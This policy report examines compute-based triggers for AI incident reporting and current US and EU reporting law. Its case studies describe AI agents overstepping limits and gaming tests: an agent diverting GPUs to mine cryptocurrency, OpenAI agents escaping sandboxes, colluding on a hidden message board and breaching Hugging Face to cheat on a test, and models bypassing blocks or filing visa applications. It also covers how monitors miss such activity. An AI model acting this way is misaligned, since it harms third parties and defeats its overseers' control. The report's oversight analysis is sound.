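# Compute-based incident reporting for AI: chip activity, power draw and cluster size as triggers

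## What does it mean to tie incident reporting to compute?

Compute-based incident reporting is an approach to regulating AI in which a measurable event in computing hardware triggers a legal duty to report or explain. "Compute" means the calculation that AI hardware performs. The event might be an undeclared training run, an unexplained jump in electricity use, or a group of chips larger than the one on file with the regulator. No law seems to work this way yet. The idea combines research on how outsiders could check what an AI data centre is doing with the much older practice of incident reporting in fields such as aviation. The two have developed mostly separately.

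Suppose a company has told its regulator that a data centre only serves a finished AI model to paying users. The regulator has its own power meter on the cable that feeds the building. For months the reading varies irregularly as users come and go. Then one evening the power draw starts to rise and fall about once a second, and this continues for hours. Training a model tends to produce that rhythm, unlike serving one. Under a compute-based reporting rule, the company now has a fixed time, say three days, to explain the change in writing, whether or not anyone there thinks something has gone wrong.

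Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied almost exactly this situation on simulated power data. They framed the problem as deciding whether the site is running the work it declared or has swapped that work for a training run. They say their method detects a periodic schedule, not training as such. Other equipment can cycle too, and they give the example of a power-management controller that oscillated on an Nvidia A100 chip.

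The alarm requires the company to explain itself but does not prove a breach. The company might say that a controller was faulty, or that a customer had started a small permitted job and nobody updated the declaration. It might also say that it does not know, which is perhaps the most worrying answer, since an intruder or a malfunctioning AI agent could be using the chips. A company that was training in secret would presumably give one of the innocent explanations, so somebody has to check whatever the company says.

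### Who decides that there is something to report

Most existing reporting duties depend on the developer's judgement. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in European, Californian and New York law and found that they describe reportable events by the harm done or, in a few clauses, by how the model behaved. The company that built or runs the system usually has to notice the event and decide whether it fits the definition, and that company also has the most to lose from reporting it.

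*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) surveys nine safety-critical industries and gives examples of companies using loose definitions to avoid reporting. When the American road-safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, the carmakers denied that there were defects or that the defects concerned safety. One later recalled vehicles for the fault in question. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies in those states did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

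Other systems rely on reports of suspected problems, as when a pilot reports a close call or a bank queries an odd transfer. Nobody has to establish harm first, and the person who reports is often not the one at fault. But these systems need people who watch for problems and are willing to report them. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute this partly to NASA running it, rather than the aviation regulator, and to reporters getting confidentiality and some protection from penalties. A similar system for railways, modelled on the aviation one, attracted 23 of about 800 companies.

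Under a measured rule, an operator must report when a reading, such as power draw, crosses a threshold or departs from what the operator declared. The operator no longer decides whether to report, but the reading doesn't establish the cause. Judgement moves to the regulator, who has to set the threshold, define what counts as a departure, and decide whether the operator's explanation is good enough.

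A measured rule also misses incidents that don't show up in hardware measurements. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice uses about as much electricity as one that gives sound advice. Even purpose-built monitoring leaves gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. A compute trigger could therefore supplement the other kinds of rule but could hardly replace them.

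A hardware reading can supply only one part of a reporting law, the trigger. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a reporting duty into an addressee, a trigger, a period and a consequence, and finds that half of the jurisdictions it covers have no such duty. A legislature would still have to decide who receives the report, how soon it is due, and what happens to an operator who fails to report.

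Wei and Heim use "incident" for an event that caused harm or could have done so, and call the harmless ones near misses. Reporting is generally mandatory for serious harm and voluntary for near misses. A compute trigger would impose a mandatory duty well before either, when there may be no incident at all. An undeclared training run can be harmless. That is a reason to require only an explanation at first, rather than a full incident report.

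### Chips, operations and the rhythm of training

AI work runs on specialised processors called GPUs or accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100. Several of them sit in one computer, and many computers joined by fast networking form a cluster that can work on a single job. A data centre may house one or more clusters. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines an operation as a single calculation, typically adding or multiplying two numbers.

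Operations and operations per second are easy to confuse, partly because people abbreviate both as some form of "FLOP". The first is a total and the second is a rate, as with distance and speed. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak in the number format common in training. If a job achieves 40% of that peak, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and complete around 10^25 operations in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). The same work can be expressed as 7.2 million chip-hours.

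Training adjusts a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model to answer a user. When many chips train one model, they work in steps. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the parameters should change, which takes a lot of arithmetic and power. The chips then combine their results over the network, and power falls while they do. No chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished the current one, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together. In the model of power draw that Kimpson and colleagues use, this happens between 0.5 and 1.5 times per second.

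During inference, the serving software adds and drops user requests at every step, and separate copies of the model run independently, so their fluctuations in power draw partly cancel. The total fluctuation of M independent copies grows only as the square root of M, so a hundred copies fluctuate about ten times as much as one. A hundred chips running in lockstep, as in training, fluctuate a hundred times as much as one chip. This difference is why a power meter outside a building might be able to distinguish training from inference.

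Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat that the cooling plant must remove, so heavy computing raises both power draw and the demand for cooling. Kimpson and colleagues use illustrative values of 850 watts of peak working power and 250 watts of constant overhead per accelerator board. At those values, 10,000 boards at full load draw 11 megawatts. Power doesn't convert to operations at a fixed rate, though, because newer chips perform more operations per joule, and a chip waiting for data still draws power while calculating very little.

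### What each party can see

The developer knows the most about a job, including its code, data, model and purpose, but may not know what every job on its cluster is doing at a given moment.

Cloud operators need records to bill customers for the hardware they rent. Heim and colleagues argue that these records, along with basic technical data on how customers use the machines, are probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute a job used. The operator cannot tell from them what data went into the training or how the model behaves, unless the customer shares its code. Often the developer and the cloud operator are the same company, in which case the operator is not an outside check on the developer.

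An electricity supplier sees the whole site's consumption. Ordinary billing meters record totals over many minutes, so they would show a large jump in use but average out fluctuations that repeat every second.

The verifier is the regulator or inspectorate that checks the operator's statements. It sees what the rule entitles it to see, which in the opening example is one declaration and one meter. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier owns the meter and that the operator controls everything behind it, including which jobs run, when they run, and any equipment that smooths the load. Even far better access would leave some questions open. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

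*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) examines outward signs of AI systems operating beyond human control. It notes that the cloud providers and other vendors who hold the relevant traces are not the organisations now watching for AI safety risks. A reporting duty triggered by a compute reading could also help get this information to the organisations that want it.

### Thresholds and triggers

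AI laws already use compute figures, but nearly always as thresholds to determine whom a law covers, rather than as triggers to signal that something has happened.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, shows the difference. According to a forum post on the bill, *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (ten months' work for the 10,000 chips above) becomes a "frontier developer". It must then report any critical safety incident, such as unauthorised access to a model's parameters or loss of control of the model, within 72 hours. The operation count determines which developers must report, but the 72 hours start with the incident.

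Power figures can work the same way. A Senate bill described in King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) would require data centres with a demand of 25 megawatts or more to disclose their electricity use every year. A site that draws a steady 30 megawatts would have to file every year even if nothing unusual had happened. A site that declared 4 megawatts but drew 10 would not have to file, even though compute triggers are meant to catch that kind of discrepancy.

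The distinction is sometimes unclear. Shavit thought compute monitoring could support, among other rules, a requirement to report large training runs, and under such a rule a count of operations would trigger a duty to report. But the reported run might be entirely ordinary, and the report's purpose would be to make regulators aware of new capabilities. A trigger for incident reporting has to detect an anomaly, such as an undeclared run or power use that the declared work cannot account for.

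### Where the idea comes from

Shavit's paper was an early and detailed design for monitoring compute to check whether large training runs followed rules. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The chips' owner would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would test whether the snapshots from a random sample of chips matched the records. Tracking chip sales would stop anyone from keeping a secret stock. The precedent was nuclear inspection, where much the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

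Later work relied more on record-keeping. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe data centres that record what their chips did and then show that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to hide a violation. They thought that classifying work by power use alone would probably be difficult against a determined government. Kimpson and colleagues report more encouraging results, but these come from simulations that leave out an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, caution that proof that an operator kept within a technical limit does not show that the limit reduces the danger, and this applies to any trigger.

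Incident reporting comes from a different tradition. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) credits systematic incident monitoring with safety improvements in aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. These systems often exist to help an industry learn from its mistakes, and Wei and Heim found that learning is hard to combine with punishment, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer information. Verification researchers, by contrast, assume that an operator will cheat if it can. A scheme that combines reporting with verification has to work with both views of the operator, and it is not obvious that they are compatible.

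The closest precedent for a compute trigger is a passage in Heim and colleagues' proposal for cloud companies. Customers would state what they will use the hardware for, and the provider would compare this with actual use and flag any mismatch for further investigation. The provider may also ask the customer for a justification, much as a bank asks about a suspicious transaction. The passage does not link these checks to incident law or define a reading that would start a reporting deadline.

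Other work discusses incident reporting and compute monitoring without tying one to the other. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments track compute resources and, separately, that they consider mandatory incident reporting. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also recommends incident reporting and compute monitoring separately in a 2026 report on automated AI research. Bollinger and colleagues come closer to linking the two. They count billing anomalies and patterns in compute purchases among the possible signs of lost control, but they propose them as leads for analysts, not as events that an operator must report.

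As of December 2026, no published proposal seems to fully tie incident reporting to compute. This is a little surprising, because Lennart Heim co-wrote both the cloud proposal and the survey of incident reporting.

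## Would a compute trigger have caught the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

A compute trigger would have missed most of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026. Five incidents are reasonable cases to check: an Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency, the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian Medicare portal, a Google model that entered three companies' systems, and an Anthropic model that filed American visa applications. In the last four, the model misbehaved during a test run by the developer or an outside laboratory, and the chips probably did much the same work as they would have for a well-behaved model.

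This is only probable, because nobody seems to have published power or chip readings from any of the five incidents. We can only infer what the hardware would have recorded from the kind of work it was doing.

### Which failures leave a trace in the hardware

Chips leave the clearest trace when they do a different kind of work than declared, such as mining cryptocurrency instead of training a model. Mining chips don't have to pause to combine results over a network, so their power draw should stay high and steady instead of rising and falling with each training step. The change is easier to see from outside when more chips switch.

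An AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) can also stay within its permitted kind of work but use more chips than planned, or use them for longer. Its total chip-hours then exceed the plan, provided the plan was written down and precise enough to compare against.

Most research on compute verification has aimed to detect undeclared training. A large training run should be visible in how the site's power draw rises and falls.

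Ordinary authorised inference with harmful content, such as a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, gives a meter nothing to pick up.

Lastly, a model might run on hardware outside any monitored site, for instance a stolen copy on rented servers in another country. The meters at the developer's data centre would still read normally.

### Alibaba's agent and the diverted chips

*Let It Flow* (Wang et al., 2025) describes ROME, an agent built for programming and similar work. Part of its training was reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly attempts tasks in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and the training process rewards successful attempts. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency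 mining.

The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times and across several runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Nobody had asked it to mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks didn't require it. Wang and colleagues report that the agent diverted GPU capacity from training and raised their operating costs. In their account of the incident, they don't give the number of chips, the hours or the date, and they mention no report to any authority.

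Of the five cases, this is the only one in which chips did different work from the work declared. Whether a compute trigger would have caught it depends heavily on where the measurement is taken. Suppose the agent had taken eight boards in a cluster of 10,000. Kimpson and colleagues use 850 watts of working power per board for illustration. At that figure, the eight boards would account for at most 6.8 kilowatts of a total of 11 megawatts, or about 0.06%. Nobody would notice that on a building's meter, and the change would be even smaller if the boards had already been busy training.

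Telemetry from individual chips would be more likely to reveal mining. A board that never pauses while its neighbours pause at every step ought to stand out. A mining program that shares a chip with the training job would slow that chip and make all the others wait for it. Reinforcement learning probably makes both signs fainter, though, because the chips spend much of their time generating the agent's attempts, which looks like inference, and some of it waiting for tools.

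In the event the firewall caught it. The team used its own telemetry only afterwards, to work out what was causing the traffic.

### The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had no part in the test. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got out to the internet on 8 July through a flaw in a shared internal service, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for a way to cheat on the test.

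For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), working for the independent evaluator METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although they should have been isolated from one another, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

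Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, having also informed law enforcement. When it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that the attacker was an autonomous agent system but not whose model the system used.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI led to an investigation that found stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI's staff reported the credentials to Hugging Face the following day and learned that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

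OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning on the internal network. On-call staff traced the scanning to the hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and took it down. Responders investigating the outage found that somebody had taken administrator control of the service, so they rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

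Throughout the incident, the chips were probably just running a large, authorised batch of inference. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many stopped early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. These starts and stops probably caused the biggest changes in the test's power draw. A regulator who asked about them would have been told, truthfully, that OpenAI was running a test. The attack itself was slow by computing standards. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or fewer than three a minute. The agents did a good deal of reasoning on OpenAI's chips to produce those actions, and Wijk and colleagues call their transcripts extremely long. But outsiders can't estimate how much reasoning there was, and OpenAI redacted some of the figures as intellectual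 property.

OpenAI did find one pattern involving compute. The longer a model could reason about its task, the more likely its agent was to join the message board. Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on such a task tends to keep going, so unusually heavy compute use might serve as a warning sign.

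It would be a poor trigger. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the fewest that "tens of thousands" allows, and spread them evenly over the tasks. About 4,400 would have had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents, stuck or not, were on the board. If a rule flagged every stuck agent, at least 73% of the flagged runs would be false alarms. OpenAI had also authorised the long runs, so they were not longer than planned.

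The case therefore counts as ordinary authorised inference. Some of the agents' commands ran on Hugging Face's machines and on a third company's cloud service, but the models apparently stayed on OpenAI's chips.

### Three quieter cases

On 18 June 2026, during another internal OpenAI test, an agent was looking up public spending on medicines. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has a statistics portal that researchers use. When the portal blocked some of the agent's requests, the agent bypassed the block. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Australian government did not notice. The prime minister said its inquiry will also examine why, according to The Times of Israel's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked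 government medical website*.

OpenAI found the activity in August while reviewing its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face affair. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public disclosures mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and said it had spent the time in between validating and investigating the facts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that suggest there were delays in Canberra too.

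Google's case happened at an outside laboratory, the Israeli firm Irregular, which was testing Gemini's hacking skills against practice targets in May 2026. A bug in the test environment left the model with internet access, and it got into the systems of three real companies (TechRadar, *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing*). Google said the model stopped in all three instances. Irregular told Google in late July, and the affected companies were contacted during the investigation. The incident became public in September, when Sabin (2026) reported it in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

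Gemini presumably ran on Google's chips while Irregular ran the test environment. If so, Google's hardware would have recorded a customer's inference requests among an enormous number of others. The suspicious traffic would have come from Irregular's computers, which were probably doing very little AI computation. Even if a reading at Google had set off an alarm, the people who had to explain it would not have known what was happening in the test.

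The visa applications submitted by an Anthropic model took the longest to surface. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official said the model submitted 19 in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. PJ Media is an opinion site, but the total also appears in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, where a department spokesman said all 20 were incomplete and the department didn't process them. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September 2026 and told the government on 8 or 9 October (accounts differ).

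Anthropic has described a test in which a model could not use the practice version of a government form, found the real website and submitted the form there. Anthropic didn't name the agency. It also disclosed that on 18 July another of its models had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter stopped the tip, and the police heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October.

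A model might fill in 20 web forms in a few minutes on one server. Measuring a data centre's power draw or counting the chips in a cluster would not detect that.

Leaving aside whether any law required a report, the delays were mostly long.

| Case | Who noticed | Time until victims or authorities heard from the developer or tester | Likely trace in the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ROME | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | No report mentioned | Chips doing different work |
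| Hugging Face | The victim | 9 days from the first break-in | Ordinary authorised inference |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | 84 days | Ordinary authorised inference |
| Gemini | Irregular told Google | Unclear; Google itself heard after about two months or more | Ordinary authorised inference |
| Visa applications | Anthropic, in a later review | About 14 months for the first 19 | Ordinary authorised inference |

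### What outsiders found, and what nobody has found

Some incidents came to light without the developers' help. The research organisation Transluce searched the public records of urlquery.net, a web-security service through which agents had been sending requests. It found traces of the agents' activity going back to 6 March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. In late May, agents that could not get what they were looking for by normal means probed for weaknesses at the University of New Mexico's digital library and at Data USA, a site for public statistics. Transluce found no evidence that either attempt succeeded.

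*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added the records of a Portuguese web archive. The researchers found failed attacks on a US Department of Education site and on Library and Archives Canada, along with less serious probing of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and agencies, and five states. They did not find any agent in these records that had reached non-public information. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described Transluce's evidence that OpenAI's agents may still have been targeting websites in September, after OpenAI had published its account of the July incident.

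The outside records can also change how an incident looks. Australia's deputy prime minister said that the agents' contact with three other Australian websites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared to have been entirely normal. Transluce found that agents at the institute ran into a block on automated visitors and then fetched a file from a server the institute used for testing its site. The file was public, so both descriptions are defensible, but a regulator who heard only the first would have had no reason to ask further questions.

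The known cases are almost certainly an undercount. Transluce can find only agents that sent their requests through services with public records. An agent that contacts a website directly is recorded in the website's own logs, which the owner may never check, as seems to have happened in Australia.

The developers' own reviews also started late. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts in July 2026, after OpenAI's admission. It looked first at hacking tests and only later at ordinary tests with internet access. That is presumably why forms from August 2025 came to light in October 2026. A developer that has not done such a review could have similar cases without knowing it.

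Even when someone finds the activity, it can be hard to tell whose it was. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of what it found to OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a possible case from October 2026 of agents searching historical newspapers, with the model and operator unknown. It also describes MiniMax, GLM and Grok models that tried to get past registration and bot checks during public benchmark runs. Anyone can download GLM 5.2, so those runs could have taken place on almost anyone's hardware. Of the incidents covered here, they are the closest to models running outside any monitored site, although nothing suggests that anyone had stolen the models or that the models were running themselves.

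### Does this sink the idea?

The obvious objection to a compute trigger is that it would not have fired in most of these incidents, and for incidents of this kind the objection seems correct. Four of the five main cases, and apparently everything Transluce found, involved compute use that looked normal. Better sensors wouldn't help much, because the chips were doing what their operators had said they would do.

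A duty to explain might still have helped in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and only its own staff assessed them. If the outage of 4 July had obliged OpenAI to send a regulator a written explanation within three days of discovering it, someone outside the company would have known by 8 July, three days before the break-in, that agents in a hacking test had taken over an internal service. But a crashed service would have triggered that report, and a power meter would not have helped.

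OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule internally, based on automated monitoring of its models' reasoning. If the staff on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

A defender of compute triggers can reply that they exist for other dangers, namely secret training, stolen or self-run models, and diverted capacity. These incidents provide little evidence of those dangers. Capacity was diverted at least once, at Alibaba, but nobody has published the scale. None of the cases here involved a secret training run, a stolen model, or a model that had copied itself onto other hardware.

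The OpenAI incident makes self-run models a little easier to imagine. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own cloud clusters. The next day responders shut down six pods (units of running software) that models had created. OpenAI doesn't report that any of these did AI computation. To run a copy of a model, an agent would have to start its own programs on somebody's cluster, which these agents could do. It would also need the model's parameters and suitable chips. A regulator might have spotted the programs by comparing a log of running jobs with the declared ones, but a power meter would almost certainly have missed them.

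Such a log could also help after an incident. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the model family behind the attack had stopped. They later found another version still running at low traffic and shut it down on 29 July. A record of which jobs run on which chips would be one way to check a statement that a model no longer runs anywhere.

Secret training would be missing from a list like this one even if it happened. People found these incidents through network traffic, security alerts and transcripts, which are good for finding agents that interfere with other computers. A developer that secretly trained a model inside its own data centre would leave nothing for Transluce to find and would not set off its own firewall. The known incidents are therefore a poor guide to how common secret training is. They also give no evidence that it happens, so a trigger aimed at it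 has to be justified by how much damage such a run could do.

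## What must be reported today, and who decides?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all legally require AI developers to report serious incidents, but the developer decides, at least at first, whether there is anything to report. The deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident or learns enough to believe that one has occurred, and no outsider's measurement can start it.

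### What counts as an incident

The three state laws are nearly identical. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning.

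Four kinds of event qualify as a "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's parameters without authorisation, and somebody dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
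- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed. If someone stole a frontier model's parameters, the first clause would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody got hurt. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise this clause in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, but they quote looser wording from SB 53's whistleblower protections, which also counts damage to property. The reporting duty doesn't count property damage, so it leaves a wider gap than they describe.

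Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risks. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that these developers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of fundamental rights. The Act requires a report "without undue delay". The Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

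### When the deadline starts

| Law | Deadline | What starts it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
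| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the danger.

The state penalties for not reporting apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company has the same duty to report but faces no fine under these clauses if it doesn't. For a company just above that threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The European maximum, set out in KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, is at least 15 times as large.

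A company in California could also delay reporting by arguing that it has not "discovered" an incident until it has finished investigating. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its delay in telling Australia about the Medicare portal. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois makes this argument harder, because the 72 hours start once the company has enough facts to support that belief, even if it has not reached a conclusion.

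But the company still has to learn the facts. Anthropic took until late September to detect the false murder tip its model made in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia police criticised the delay. Even if the tip had qualified as an incident, a 72-hour deadline could have removed only the last week or two of the almost twelve weeks before the police heard. A compute trigger would start the deadline at the time of an unusual reading, but this case would not have produced one.

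The developer is also the first to argue how an event should be classified. California's report form must include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. Members of the public can file reports too, but the state office has to review only those from developers. California and Illinois also protect staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a breach of the law. This helps when an employee knows about a problem and disagrees with how the company has handled it.

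### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

California officials said the intrusion fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. That is unsurprising, since nobody was killed or injured and nobody has reported damage close to a billion dollars.

The clause on deception is a closer fit. The exception for tests might not have applied, because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Still, the state would have had to show that the agents used deception against OpenAI and that this revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly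 met the states' standard for reporting.

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic each told the Commission about their incidents before they became public. It is disputed whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. The attack arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance isn't binding.

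Some lawyers also argue that the Act covers only models on the market, which would exclude a model in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official offered a compromise, under which the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. On that reading, a dangerous event that stayed inside OpenAI's own network would probably not be reportable, however close it came to getting out.

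The Commission does not seem to have opened formal proceedings as of early December 2026, though news reports disagree. Punto Informatico in October, and Fischer and Presta on 30 November, described an investigation as already open. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, says that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings that month but may wait until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The earlier reports were probably calling those requests an investigation.

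The Commission's questions show how much it depends on the companies. It asked how many incidents there were and which affected European businesses, according to KultureGeek. The replies arrived on 24 November, more than four months after the break-in.

### The federal steps of autumn 2026

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has broken out of a test. The White House began to ask for such reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Its task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. The task force called this a national security duty and not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. But its statement specified no penalty and no way to check compliance, so it is hard to call this a legal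 duty.

At its first formal meeting a few days later, the force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to work out how laboratories should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government, according to Hoefer.

On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents: NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Their definition of an incident is much broader than the states'. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's means of oversight. Hoefer notes that the definition applies whether or not the incident affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable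 or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

The Hugging Face intrusion and the visa applications both seem to fit the definition of a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent's obeying an attacker's hidden instructions would not count as one, because the agencies treat such actions as instructed.

The operator still decides whether an action was significant and uninstructed, and then whether to tell anyone, because the practices call only for companies to voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA.

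### Does any of this mention compute?

None of the states' incident definitions refers to hardware. SB 53 discusses computing only in the operation count that decides who is covered and in its plan for a public computing cluster.

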